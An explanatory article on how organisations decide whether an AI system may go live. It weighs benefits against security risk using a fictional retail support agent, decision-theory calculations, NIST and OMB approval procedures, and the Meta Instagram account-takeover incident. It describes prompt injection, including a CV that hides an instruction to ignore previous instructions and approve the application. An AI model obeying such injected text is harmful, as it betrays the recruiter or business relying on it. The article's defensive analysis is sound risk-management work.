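# Deciding when an AI system may go live: weighing benefits against security risks

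## What a go-live decision is and who makes it

A go-live decision is an organisation's decision about whether a computer system may start to act on real users, data or equipment. Banks, hospitals and government departments have made such decisions about ordinary software for decades. With an AI system, the people deciding weigh what they hope to gain (quicker service, lower costs, sometimes better care) against the harm the system may do through its own mistakes or because an attacker misuses it.

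Suppose an online retailer has built a support agent. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, and this one can read customers' emails, look up their records and issue refunds. A language model, which is a program trained to predict text, chooses each step. The retailer rents the model from a supplier. For two months the agent has worked on a practice mailbox. Colleagues wrote the complaints, the team invented the customer records, and the refunds went to a dummy account.

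Once the agent goes live, the records describe real people, with home addresses and order histories. A refund moves real money, which the retailer may not get back. Anyone with an email address can write to the agent, whereas during the trial everyone who wrote to it worked for the retailer and wanted it to succeed. This last change probably matters most for security, but it is easy to overlook because it happens without any extra work.

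In December 2025, for example, Meta promised that an AI support assistant would make it "faster and simpler" to get back into a locked Facebook or Instagram account, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The rollout began in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta's own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026). The account takeovers began around 17 April, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). Strangers asked the assistant to send the verification code for someone else's account to their own email address, then used the code to reset the password and take over the account. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and switched the tool off the same day.

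In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, associate general counsel Amber Hannah wrote that the AI tool had "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in a separate piece of code, which did not check that the email address belonged to the account. She may well be right, but a decision to go live covers the whole path from a stranger's message to a password reset, including the code that should have made that check.

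### The possible answers

People call this a "go/no-go" decision, though there are at least five possible answers. For the support agent, *go* means that it handles the whole mailbox with all its tools. *Go with conditions* means that it starts provided that, for example, a member of staff approves every refund above £50 and the team fixes two known flaws within a month. A *limited go* is a smaller launch, in which the agent receives one email in fifty, or drafts replies and has no access to refunds. Conditions and limits can overlap. *Delay* puts the decision off until something specific has happened, such as another round of attack tests. A delay without a date is often a refusal that nobody wanted to sign. *No* means that the retailer keeps its present way of answering customers.

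Some institutions have formal versions of these answers. In the US military, under DISA's *DISN Connection Process Guide* (2016) (DISA is the Defense Information Systems Agency), an official grants an authorisation to operate, grants an interim authorisation to test, or denies authorisation. The British government spreads the answer over several gates, a gate being a point at which a system may not proceed until it meets stated conditions and someone approves. CDDO's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, from the Central Digital and Data Office, has four:

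| Gate | What the approvers ask |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Is it worth pursuing, and can we identify the risk? |
| Managed beta | Is it safe with limited users under controlled conditions? |
| Beta | Is it safe with real users, real data and real constraints? |
| Live | Is it safe, reliable and continuously assured at scale? |

Calling the last gate "live" can mislead, because the support agent starts acting on real customers by the beta gate, and perhaps as early as managed beta. The decision that first exposes anyone to harm therefore comes well before the live decision.

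It helps to agree beforehand on the criteria for each possible decision. *Assess Readiness for Go-Live*, guidance from the US General Services Administration for agencies moving to a provider's system, advises the agency and provider to set measurable criteria at the start and make a preliminary decision 30 to 60 days before launch. They also write a contingency plan for a decision not to launch and for a rollback, which is a quick return to the earlier version or process. A retailer that dismisses its support staff in the week before launch has no such fallback, so deciding not to launch becomes very expensive.

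### Who takes part, and who bears the loss

At the retailer, the business sponsor is the head of customer support, who wants the agent and pays for it. A security reviewer works out what an attacker could do with the agent and reports the findings, but usually can't stop the launch. The risk owner is the named person who accepts and answers for the residual risk, which is the risk of running the system that remains after all protections are in place.

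Not all of these roles always take part in the decision. GSA lists an executive sponsor, a business owner, a programme manager, and functional and technical leads for both the customer and the provider, but it names no security role. US federal security rules fill that gap. *RMF Authorize Step* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a step meant to provide accountability by requiring a senior official to determine whether the security and privacy risk is acceptable. The rule itself, reprinted in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires the official to authorise the system before operations begin.

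Under NIST's glossary entry *security authorization to operate*, the official who grants this authorisation to operate, or ATO, explicitly accepts risk to an agency's operations and assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. One person therefore accepts risk on behalf of people who were not consulted. The official often also holds the system's budget or runs the mission it supports, so the formal risk owner may have a good deal to gain from the launch.

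The same problem is easier to see at the retailer. Shorter queues and a smaller wage bill show up in the sponsor's figures within weeks, and the cost of stolen refunds appears in the finance department's. If the agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger, the customer bears the loss and may never learn how it happened. The problem can arise without bad faith, because the sponsor sees the benefit every day, while the loss is uncertain, comes later and falls mostly on someone else.

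At Meta, account holders bore most of the loss. Meta told Maine's attorney general that the attack may have affected 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* explains that this is an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from rightful owners. Attackers reportedly sold some high-profile accounts. They could also have accessed direct messages, dates of birth and phone numbers, though Meta said it did not know what, if anything, they had looked at. Meta lost the tool for a time and had to review similar recovery systems across its platforms, but it could weigh these losses against the savings it had hoped for.

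AI agents also make it harder to say afterwards who was responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, warns that when several agents each handle part of a payment approval, it can be difficult to find which component or design choice caused an error. It advises organisations to set out in policy who owns the risks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and extends it to outside vendors. If the retailer's contract does not settle who answers for a bad refund, the retailer and its model supplier will be arguing about it after the refund has been paid.

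### How AI differs from ordinary software

A conventional refund program applies fixed rules, so a tester who has seen it refuse a late claim can expect it to refuse the next one. The six agencies note that an agent can act differently even when given identical prompts, because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text, or changes in its environment. A successful test of the support agent therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act the same way again.

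The supplier can also change the model. An update to an ordinary refund program usually changes particular functions, which the retailer can test. A new version of a language model, however, may change how the agent handles any email, and neither company can list in advance which emails will be affected. The retailer may therefore be running a system that nobody there has approved, even if it has changed nothing itself.

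Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. Suppose a recruiter tells a language model to judge whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader sees a normal CV, but the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's as one stretch of text, and may follow the applicant's. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

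The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form, for instance. Programmers can reliably prevent it by sending the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text. Filters and training can make an attack harder, but he advises risk owners to expect some residual risk however good the product they buy. For the support agent, this means any customer email may contain an instruction about refunds that the agent has the power to carry out.

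*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no instruction, only keywords or fabricated experience hidden in type that was tiny or matched the background. That trick would also work on a plain keyword search. So perhaps 200 CVs at most carried an outright order of the kind David C describes.

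Kingery (2026) reports in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Duke University's account of the study, that for ethical reasons the researchers did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome. Some applicants may also have unknowingly copied the text with a template. The study therefore provides evidence about attempts but little about damage. These were mostly ordinary job applicants who knew nothing about the system screening their resumes, and an agent that pays out money will probably attract more determined attempts.

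Not every failure of an AI product comes from prompt injection. If Meta's account is correct, the attackers in the Instagram takeovers made a plain request and ordinary code failed to block it, though The Indian Express described the attacks as prompt injection. A reviewer who had looked only at the model's resistance to manipulation could have approved the assistant and missed the flaw.

### Releasing a model and running a system

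The retailer's supplier made a separate decision when it released the model, and the two are easy to confuse because people call both "deployment". Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, use the word for making a model available to others, whether all at once, gradually, or only through the developer's own servers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. When a model crosses a threshold, some companies withhold release and others apply stricter protections. The companies largely choose their own thresholds, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

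An organisation putting an AI system into its own operations has to assess different things from the model's developer. IMDA's framework directs it to consider the scope of the actions an agent can take, whether those actions are reversible, and how much the agent decides for itself. A retailer, for example, can sometimes reverse a mistaken refund but cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address. The model's developer knows nothing about the retailer's refund tool or customers, and the retailer has little means of checking how the developer trained the model. The developer's decision to release the model therefore cannot replace the retailer's own decision to go live.

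What counts as going live is less clear when developers use new models inside their own companies, often before anyone outside has access. Ziosi and colleagues point out that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

### Five views and three questions

People who agree on all of this still disagree about how to decide. Five views recur:

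- A named official should approve each system before use, accept its residual risk in writing, and answer for it.
- Security has to be settled in the design, by building the system so that its structure limits what an attacker can achieve even when the model is fooled.
- Organisations should release a system in stages, opening it to more users, data or powers only when the last step has produced evidence that the next is safe.
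- Delay is the larger risk, because people go without the benefits in the meantime and staff may turn to AI tools that nobody has approved.
- Some systems should not go live yet, because no protection now available brings their risk down to a level anyone ought to accept.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is whether tests before launch can measure the security risk. If they cannot, an official who signs has little evidence to rely on, and the case for starting small or waiting gets stronger. The second is whether an approval stays valid when the supplier changes the model or the retailer gives the agent another tool. The third is whether people skip gates, or pass systems that should have failed, when the launch date is public and the sponsor is senior to the reviewer.

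## How benefits and security risks are compared

Whichever of the five views a risk owner holds, at some point a possible gain has to go on one side and a possible harm on the other. The usual method comes from decision theory and fits on one line:

*expected net benefit = benefit − running cost − the sum of (probability of each harm × loss if it happens)*

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same decision. A 2% yearly chance of losing $4 million counts as an expected loss of $80,000 a year, because fifty retailers in the same position would together lose about $4 million a year on average.

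### One year of the support agent

The figures for this support agent are invented. The retailer expects the agent to save $600,000 of staff time in its first year and to cost $100,000 to run. It also expects to lose $60,000 to customers who talk the agent into refunds it should not pay. The main worry is that someone gets the agent to hand over customer records. A leak would cost $4 million, including customers' losses. For comparison, Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, cites 2024 IBM figures that put the average cost of a data breach at $3.48 million in retail and $4.88 million across all industries.

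The team is unsure how likely a leak is because they don't know whether the code around the model properly checks whose record it is opening. They estimate a 2% chance of a leak per year if it does, and 25% if the code has a flaw, as Meta's did. They are 70% confident that the code checks properly.

| | Code is sound (70% likely) | Code has a hole (30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | +$600,000 | +$600,000 |
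| Running cost | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Expected refund fraud | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Expected leak loss | −$80,000 (2% of $4m) | −$1,000,000 (25% of $4m) |
| Net | +$360,000 | −$560,000 |

Weighting the two columns by their likelihood gives 0.7 × $360,000 − 0.3 × $560,000, or +$84,000, so on the formula alone the retailer should launch. But no single year would produce that result. A year without a leak brings in $440,000, and a year with one loses more than $3.5 million.

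### What it is worth to find out first

Suppose a test could show for certain whether the code is sound. If the code is sound, the retailer launches and gains $360,000. If it isn't, the retailer keeps its current way of answering customers and gains nothing. Before the test, this plan is worth 0.7 × $360,000, or $252,000, which is three times the $84,000 value of launching today. The difference, $168,000, is the most the retailer should pay for the test if it causes no delay.

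Testing delays the launch, and each month of delay loses a twelfth of the $252,000 because the agent saves nothing until it goes live. After eight months, the four months left in the year are worth $84,000, the same as an immediate launch. So a free and perfect test is worth running unless it delays the launch by more than eight months.

A test that finds the hole only half the time is still valuable. The retailer would then run a 15% risk of launching with the hole in place, which reduces the $252,000 by $84,000 to $168,000. The longest worthwhile delay falls to six months. On these numbers, a security reviewer's request for six more weeks is small if the test has a decent chance of finding anything, but the delay is a pure loss if the test has no chance. When a sponsor and a reviewer disagree about the launch date, they may really be disagreeing about how good the test is.

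The calculation becomes less believable over longer periods. Over three years, it would justify a two-year delay, but by then the retailer would probably have noticed a leak and fixed the code, or replaced the agent.

### Guessed probabilities

The answer depends heavily on the 30% figure, but the team knows too little to justify choosing 30% over 40%. At 40%, launching now loses $8,000 on average.

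More careful methods break an attack into steps and estimate each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which deals with attackers who use AI, uses a fixed question for this. The estimator considers the hardest benchmark task that a model can solve consistently, then gives the "most plausible success rate" of a particular kind of attacker, helped by that model, at one step of the attack. Smaller questions are easier to argue about, but errors in the answers multiply. If an attack has five independent steps, a 45% chance of success at each gives the whole attack about a 2% chance, while 75% at each gives it about 24%. The retailer's good and bad cases differ by roughly as much.

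Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning in the risk literature that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. They also describe robust decision-making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which planners test each option against many plausible futures instead of one forecast. The retailer can do a crude version by working backwards from the break-even point. The agent earns $440,000 without a leak, and a leak costs $4 million, so the expected gain disappears once the yearly chance of a leak passes 11%. Judging whether the chance is above or below 11% is easier than estimating it exactly, though nobody may know even that.

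The probability of a breach also depends on what the retailer does. In Choi's model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defence, both measured on a common scale. The probability of a breach is deployment divided by the sum of deployment and defence. It is one half when the two are equal and one third when defence is twice deployment. The loss from a breach grows with the scale of deployment. It also grows with the AI's capability, because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access before they have the controls to contain it.

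When breaches are expensive enough, it can be rational for a firm to deploy AI less as the AI gets better. Choi works through an upgrade from an old system to a much more capable one, using IBM's breach costs to rank industries. In retail, the AI's value to the firm rises from 2.30 to 3.42 on the model's scale, while in healthcare it falls from 1.13 to 0.50. Choi offers these numbers as illustrations, not as estimates for real firms. The result depends entirely on the assumption about access. If a firm gives the more capable agent the same permissions as the old one, the model predicts no such reversal.

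### Ruin, other people's losses, and harm that lasts

An average is a good guide for a company that makes the same bet many times. A chain running a hundred such systems can expect gains in good years to cover losses in bad ones. A retailer with $2 million in the bank and one agent can't, because the first leak may put it out of business before later gains can cover the loss. If nobody finds the hole, the chance of at least one leak within five years is about 30%. Choi argues more generally that expected loss is a lower bound on what security risk costs a risk-averse firm.

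Test results can also leave out how much harm a failure would do. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a way to put an upper limit on the probability that a system will fail in a way its testers have not yet seen. The method does not account for the harm such a failure would do, a limitation stated in the paper. A retailer might learn from it that fewer than one conversation in a hundred will produce a new kind of failure, but not whether that failure would be a rude reply or a leak of the whole customer list.

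Now suppose the retailer would pay only $1 million of the $4 million cost of a leak, in fines, letters to customers and lost trade, and customers would bear the rest. Counting only its own money, the retailer has a net benefit from launching of $420,000 if the code is sound and $190,000 if it has the hole. It should then launch either way, so it has no financial reason to run the test, which is a worse failure than a wrong estimate.

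Choi's model includes losses to outsiders by scaling up the damage from a breach. In the illustration for financial services, outsiders lose as much as the firm. The best level of deployment for the firm is 1.84, while a regulator who could limit deployment but not dictate security spending would set it at 0.26. In the illustration for healthcare, outsiders lose one and a half times as much as the firm, and the regulator would set deployment at zero. The outside losses are assumptions, but the regulator's level would be lower than the firm's whatever their size.

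Some methods count harm to people outside the firm only through the fines the firm might pay. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) extends FAIR, an established method for estimating cyber losses from their frequency and size. Its simplified calculation includes two kinds of loss, lost productivity and "fines and judgments", and it suggests estimating the fines by studying the "sanctioning psychology" of the data protection authority. This is sensible for estimating the firm's own losses, but if the regulator is lenient, the theft of a customer's address adds almost nothing to the total.

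Putting a dollar value on harms can also hide differences between them. The retailer might record a wrongly paid refund and a leaked address as $200 each, but it can sometimes get the refund back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is about releasing AI models as downloadable files, which a developer cannot recall once people have copied them. It adds a separate one-off cost for irreversible harm to the yearly benefits and harms. The retailer could do the same, counting refund fraud as a yearly cost and the disclosure of personal data as a permanent one.

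Somebody still has to choose the size of that permanent cost, and Commey shows that such choices affect which policy comes out best. Commey compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% when the ranges of the assumptions were narrower and rose to 32.3% when they were wider. Commey also points out that private interest can lead a developer to release too freely, because others bear the harm from misuse, or to withhold too much, because controlled access brings in subscriptions.

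Sunk costs affect the timing of a launch in a similar way. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies a long-standing idea from investment theory. A firm that faces uncertain returns and a cost it cannot recover should usually want more than a positive expected value before it commits, because if it waits, it can still decide not to. If connecting the agent to the retailer's systems costs $50,000 that the retailer can't get back, launching now is worth $34,000 and testing first is worth $217,000. The advantage of testing first grows from $168,000 to $183,000, because the retailer then pays the $50,000 only if the code proves sound.

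Tewari, who works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, also finds that a small pilot can be better than either launching or waiting if the company running it learns enough from it. In Tewari's model, the company can lose no more than it spends on the pilot, but the model doesn't include attackers. A pilot that handles real customer records can leak them, so the retailer could lose more than it spent.

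### Limits on the worst case

A common fix is to also require that the chance of a very large loss stay below a stated figure, whatever the expected gain. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies such a rule to a much smaller decision, whether an agent should act on something it stored earlier. The agent acts only if the expected loss is under a threshold and no greater than the loss from holding back. The probability of a loss above that threshold must also be within a limit.

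The retailer could adopt a similar rule and refuse to launch if the yearly chance of losing more than $1 million is above 5%. Taking the good and bad cases together, the chance of a leak is 8.9%, so under this rule the retailer could not launch today, even though the expected gain is positive. If a test shows that the code is sound, the chance drops to 2% and the launch can go ahead. The rule also makes testing more valuable. Because the retailer can't launch immediately, even a perfect test that takes ten months is better than no test, since the remaining two months are worth $42,000.

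With a limit of 1%, the agent would fail even with sound code. The retailer would then have to reduce the harm itself, for instance by letting the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote in.

Older industries have had a long time to settle on their limits. In American aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Ziosi and colleagues. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, a principle safety engineers call ALARP. Operators may take cost into account in that middle band, but no benefit justifies a risk above the upper limit.

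The retailer has no comparable record to draw on, so its 5% is a judgement about what it could survive, which risk managers call risk-bearing capacity. A limit set this way protects the retailer but does little for a customer whose address is exposed in a leak the retailer survives.

Measures from finance can help describe the worst case if users know what the measures leave out. Value at risk is the loss a firm expects to stay within, at a chosen level of confidence. At 90% confidence, the retailer's value at risk includes no leak, because 91.1% of years pass without one. At 95%, it jumps to the full $4 million. Conditional value at risk avoids this jump by averaging the losses in the worst years. In the worst tenth of years, the retailer's leak losses average about $3.6 million. A risk owner who saw only the 90% value at risk would approve the agent without knowing that a leak was possible.

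*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a procedure for approving changes to an agent that is already running. The organisation can state the risk as a probability of harm, an average cost, or a conditional value at risk, which the paper applies to the amount of text the agent processes. It then sets a maximum for harm and a minimum for successful tasks. The procedure compares each limit with the pessimistic end of the estimate, which improves on using a bare average because thin evidence counts against approval. But the organisation that wants the change sets these limits and also decides how to count tasks that a safety check cuts short, so a team in a hurry could pick figures that let its own proposal through. Somebody else should probably set the limits and the counting rule before the results come in.

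### Averages and vetoes

Many reviewers score a system on several criteria and combine the scores, rather than converting everything into money. If they use a plain average, a very good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. For example, an agent that scores 100 each for usefulness, documentation and monitoring but 20 for security averages 80.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes the ProofAgent Index, which makes such trades harder. It has four scores out of 100:

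- Evaluation, for how the agent behaves in tests, including hostile ones.
- Context, for the quality of its instructions, tools and safeguards.
- Compliance, for evidence that it meets the applicable rules.
- Governance, for whether the organisation can monitor and control it, with a named owner and a way to roll it back.

The index combines the four scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root. An agent with three scores of 100 and one of 20 gets 67, compared with an ordinary average of 80. In Bousetouane's trial, an agent needs 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready", so a geometric mean alone would still let this agent through with caveats.

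So the index also has vetoes, which Bousetouane calls hard blocks. They include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach in tool use, and missing evidence on a mandatory rule. Any of them caps the final score at 64, whatever the other scores are.

Bousetouane tried the index on twelve set-ups, combining three models of different strength with good or poor instructions and safeguards, in healthcare and in finance. Each set-up was scored on 25 turns of testing and was then tested on ten new turns, where four passed and eight failed. The reported measure is the chance that a failing set-up scores below a passing one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The full index reached 0.98, the version without hard blocks 0.97, a plain average of the four scores 0.94, and the Evaluation score alone 0.80.

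The detailed results do not support that ranking. Evaluation scores alone separate the set-ups that passed the exam (96 or more) from those that failed (about 52 or less), with no exceptions among the twelve. The hard blocks changed no score, because all six blocked set-ups were already below 60. Bousetouane also works at ProofAgent.ai, and the index carries that company's name.

A finance agent with scores of 96, 72, 75 and 79 passed the exam, while a healthcare agent with 52, 92, 92 and 93 failed it. A plain average ranks the failing agent higher, 82.3 to 80.5, and the geometric mean ties them at 80. Requiring at least 65 on every score would have separated them and classified the other ten agents correctly. This threshold was chosen in hindsight from a very small sample, but the result is better evidence for minimum scores than anything in the trial is for the index.

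There is a case for letting criteria offset one another. Ziosi and colleagues describe an accepted principle under which a risk may remain if the organisation has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of billing errors from software that greatly reduces the number of dangerous prescriptions. Vetoes also encourage arguments over whether a fault counts as "critical", since that decides the outcome. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

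The answer seems clearer for the retailer. Faster replies can make up for a higher running cost, because the company gets the benefit and pays the cost, but not for publishing a customer's address, because the customer gets little of the benefit. A veto therefore suits that harm, and an average is adequate for most others.

### A generator, and the plainer alternative

An official example shows how far everyday assessments are from these formulas. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance that the US cybersecurity agency published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies, for organisations such as power and water companies. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts when an industrial generator will fail:

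| Part of the assessment | What the fictional operator decided |
|---|---|
| Goal | Detect potential failures 30 days in advance |
| Security and safety requirements | Protect the data in transit and in storage, and log any access or change; use no more than 80% of network bandwidth; keep false alarms rare and informative |
| Success metrics | 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs, 10% better overall equipment effectiveness |
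| Risk | The operator might replace equipment too early |

The comparison gives numbers for the benefits but almost none for the harms. It doesn't estimate the probability of harm or the size of the loss, and "rare" could mean one false alarm a year or one a week. The success metrics will be known only after the system has run for some time, so they can help the operator decide whether to keep it, but the decision to switch it on can rest only on the requirements.

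The single risk is also an odd choice, because an operator who copied only the example would miss two dangers that CISA and its partners discuss elsewhere in the same guidance. The AI might miss a failure, and operators who had come to trust it might miss the failure too. An attacker might also get in through the new data connection. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network so that the AI needs no lasting access to it. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

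CISA and its partners tell operators to ask first whether AI is the most appropriate technology for the job, and whether an established capability would meet the need. For the generator, the established capability might be a vibration sensor with a fixed alarm level. The retailer's calculation leaves out this comparison, since it compares the agent only with doing nothing new.

Suppose the retailer could instead put a refund form on its website, with fixed rules and no language model. The form saves $300,000 a year, costs $50,000 to run and loses $30,000 to fraud. It accepts no free text, so an attacker can't use a message to make it open another customer's record. It is worth $220,000, compared with $84,000 for launching the agent today. The retailer could use the form while testing the agent. If the code is sound, switching to the agent gains a further $140,000 a year, so the perfect test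 is worth 70% of that, or $98,000.

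## The view that a named official must approve each system before use

Once the retailer has estimated what it might gain and lose by using its support agent, somebody has to decide whether to switch it on. People who favour formal approval want a named official to make that decision for each system before it handles any real data.

Supporters of this view have a good argument that it is easier to refuse a system before launch than to withdraw it afterward. A refusal before launch causes the retailer some delay and the sponsor some embarrassment. Six months later, support staff have moved to other work and customers expect instant replies, so switching the agent off is expensive, and an address that has leaked can't be made private again. If the team also has to write down what it tested, the official can ask about what it left out, and an investigator can later establish what the official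 knew.

The official should also gain nothing from the launch. A retailer may have no financial reason to test for a flaw if its customers would bear most of the cost of the resulting leak. An official who must answer for the whole loss has a reason to require the test and can refuse to sign without it. This is probably the strongest part of the case for a named official, because better estimates would not give the retailer a reason to test.

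### Seven steps to an approval

US federal agencies have worked roughly this way for about two decades. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them, requires them to follow the process in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

Suppose a federal benefits office wants an agent much like the retailer's. It reads claimants' emails, opens their records and can change the bank account that receives their payments. In a short guide for small organisations, NIST (2024) divides the work into seven steps, which the office might carry out like this:

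1. *Prepare.* The office names the people who will run the process and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It also draws an authorisation boundary, a line around the components that the approval will cover.
2. *Categorise.* It rates the harm as low, moderate or high if information leaks, if someone alters it, and if it becomes unavailable. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system.
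3. *Select.* It picks protections, which NIST calls controls, from a standard set and adjusts them. It might let the agent open only the record of the claimant who wrote in.
4. *Implement.* It builds the controls and records any departure from the plan.
5. *Assess.* Someone checks that the controls are in place, work as intended and have the desired effect. The office then writes a dated plan for fixing the weaknesses.
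6. *Authorise.* A senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. *Monitor.* The office watches for changes, such as new software, new staff or new kinds of attack, and goes back to earlier steps when it needs to.

Under the rule in the second step, one serious potential harm is enough to give the whole system a high rating. If a diverted payment would ruin a claimant, the system is rated high even if a day's outage would only be a nuisance.

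The boundary is easy to get wrong with an AI agent. The office might draw it around the model and the mailbox, and treat the code that changes bank details as an older system that somebody approved years ago. By Meta's account, the flaw behind the Instagram takeovers was in code of this kind. An official's approval of the agent within that narrow boundary would not have covered the code that failed.

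Under NIST's guide, an organisation can assess its own controls or hire an independent assessor. If it assesses its own, the official has to rely on an assessment by people who may want the system to go live.

### What the official reads and signs

The official receives an authorisation package. According to a NIST FAQ (2021), it contains the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, the plan for fixing weaknesses and sometimes a summary. The system owner, who manages the system, puts the package together. If the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package first.

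The authorising official then weighs the risk against the agency's tolerance for it and against what the agency needs the system to do. A deputy may do most of the preparation but cannot accept the risk. The system owner cannot act as the authorising official. The official may still run the programme that the system is for, so NIST overstates the effect of this separation in saying that it "eliminates the potential of a conflict of interest" between the two.

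CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, goes further by allowing only its chief information officer to sign the authorisation that every system in production use must have. The authorisation package first passes through the business owner, the system's developer, a security and privacy officer, a risk adviser and a privacy expert, and then the chief information security officer. It must include a contingency plan and the record of an exercise in which staff walked through that plan.

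The approval expires, usually after three years at CMS, and comes with terms and conditions. These conditions can matter more than the approval itself. For example, the benefits office might be allowed to use its agent to answer questions and look up payment dates, but not to change bank accounts.

The official can also refuse. The owner then has to correct the deficiencies and submit the package again, and if the system is already running, all activity stops. The official can withdraw an earlier approval when monitoring shows that the risk has become too high, or when the office breaks the conditions. NIST rules out an interim authorisation to operate, but allows a short authorisation to test a system in its real environment before all the controls are in place.

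### One system in one use

The official approves the benefits office's agent, not the language model inside it. The same model could draft press releases for another department, where a leak would do little harm because the text will soon be public. The model has no access to claimants' records until someone connects it to them. An official approving the model in general could not rate the harm from a leak, choose controls or draw a boundary, since all three depend on what the model can access.

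NIST allows some approval work to be shared. A type authorisation can cover many copies of a system if they have the same specifications, process the same kind of information and use identical controls in specified settings. Forty local benefits offices could run one approved agent, but if an office gave its copy an extra tool, that copy would fall outside the approval. An authorisation to use lets a second agency adopt a system that another has approved. The second agency avoids most of the testing, but its own official still reviews the first agency's package and decides whether to approve the system.

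### Extra rules for high-impact AI

An authorisation to operate applies to any federal system, with or without AI. In April 2025 OMB added rules for AI in memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

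- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including information the government has marked as sensitive

A system can be high-impact even if a person checks its output. OMB also presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, the movement of robots that could injure people, and fraud detection in government services. An agency official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can reopen the question at any time. The benefits agent is almost certainly high-impact, because its actions could cause claimants to lose their payments.

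OMB sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses, two of which come before launch. The first is testing that reflects the results the agency expects in the real world. An agency that rents a model it cannot inspect may query the service and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. The second method gives weaker evidence because the vendor tests its own product.

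The other is an impact assessment. It must cover the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, possible effects on the public, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. The comparison with the existing process is useful because it makes the office consider whether a plain web form would do. An agency reviewer who took no part in the development then looks for gaps. The person accepting the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign.

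The remaining five practices cover the system while it is in use. The agency monitors it for harm, trains the staff who operate it, keeps suitable human oversight, gives affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collects feedback from users and the public. OMB sets no maximum level of risk, so the signer decides what is acceptable.

OMB is less demanding than NIST about who signs. It wants agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", and it requires the reviewer, but not the signer, to be independent. A manager close to the project will understand the agent better than a chief information officer would, but will find it harder to refuse approval.

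The Chief AI Officer may waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. These are fairly strong safeguards, but the officer's job also includes promoting AI across the agency.

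Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the Chief AI Officer has certified them, though people must be able to opt out where possible. The benefits agent could therefore be used with real claimants before anyone has completed an impact assessment.

An agency must stop using an AI system if it cannot properly reduce the risk, or if a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices. Agencies had until early April 2026 to document that they follow those practices. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists described M-25-21, which it treats as the replacement for the Biden administration's guidance, as a "more flexible, agency-driven model". The Federation had earlier found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell when during a purchase they should assess the risk.

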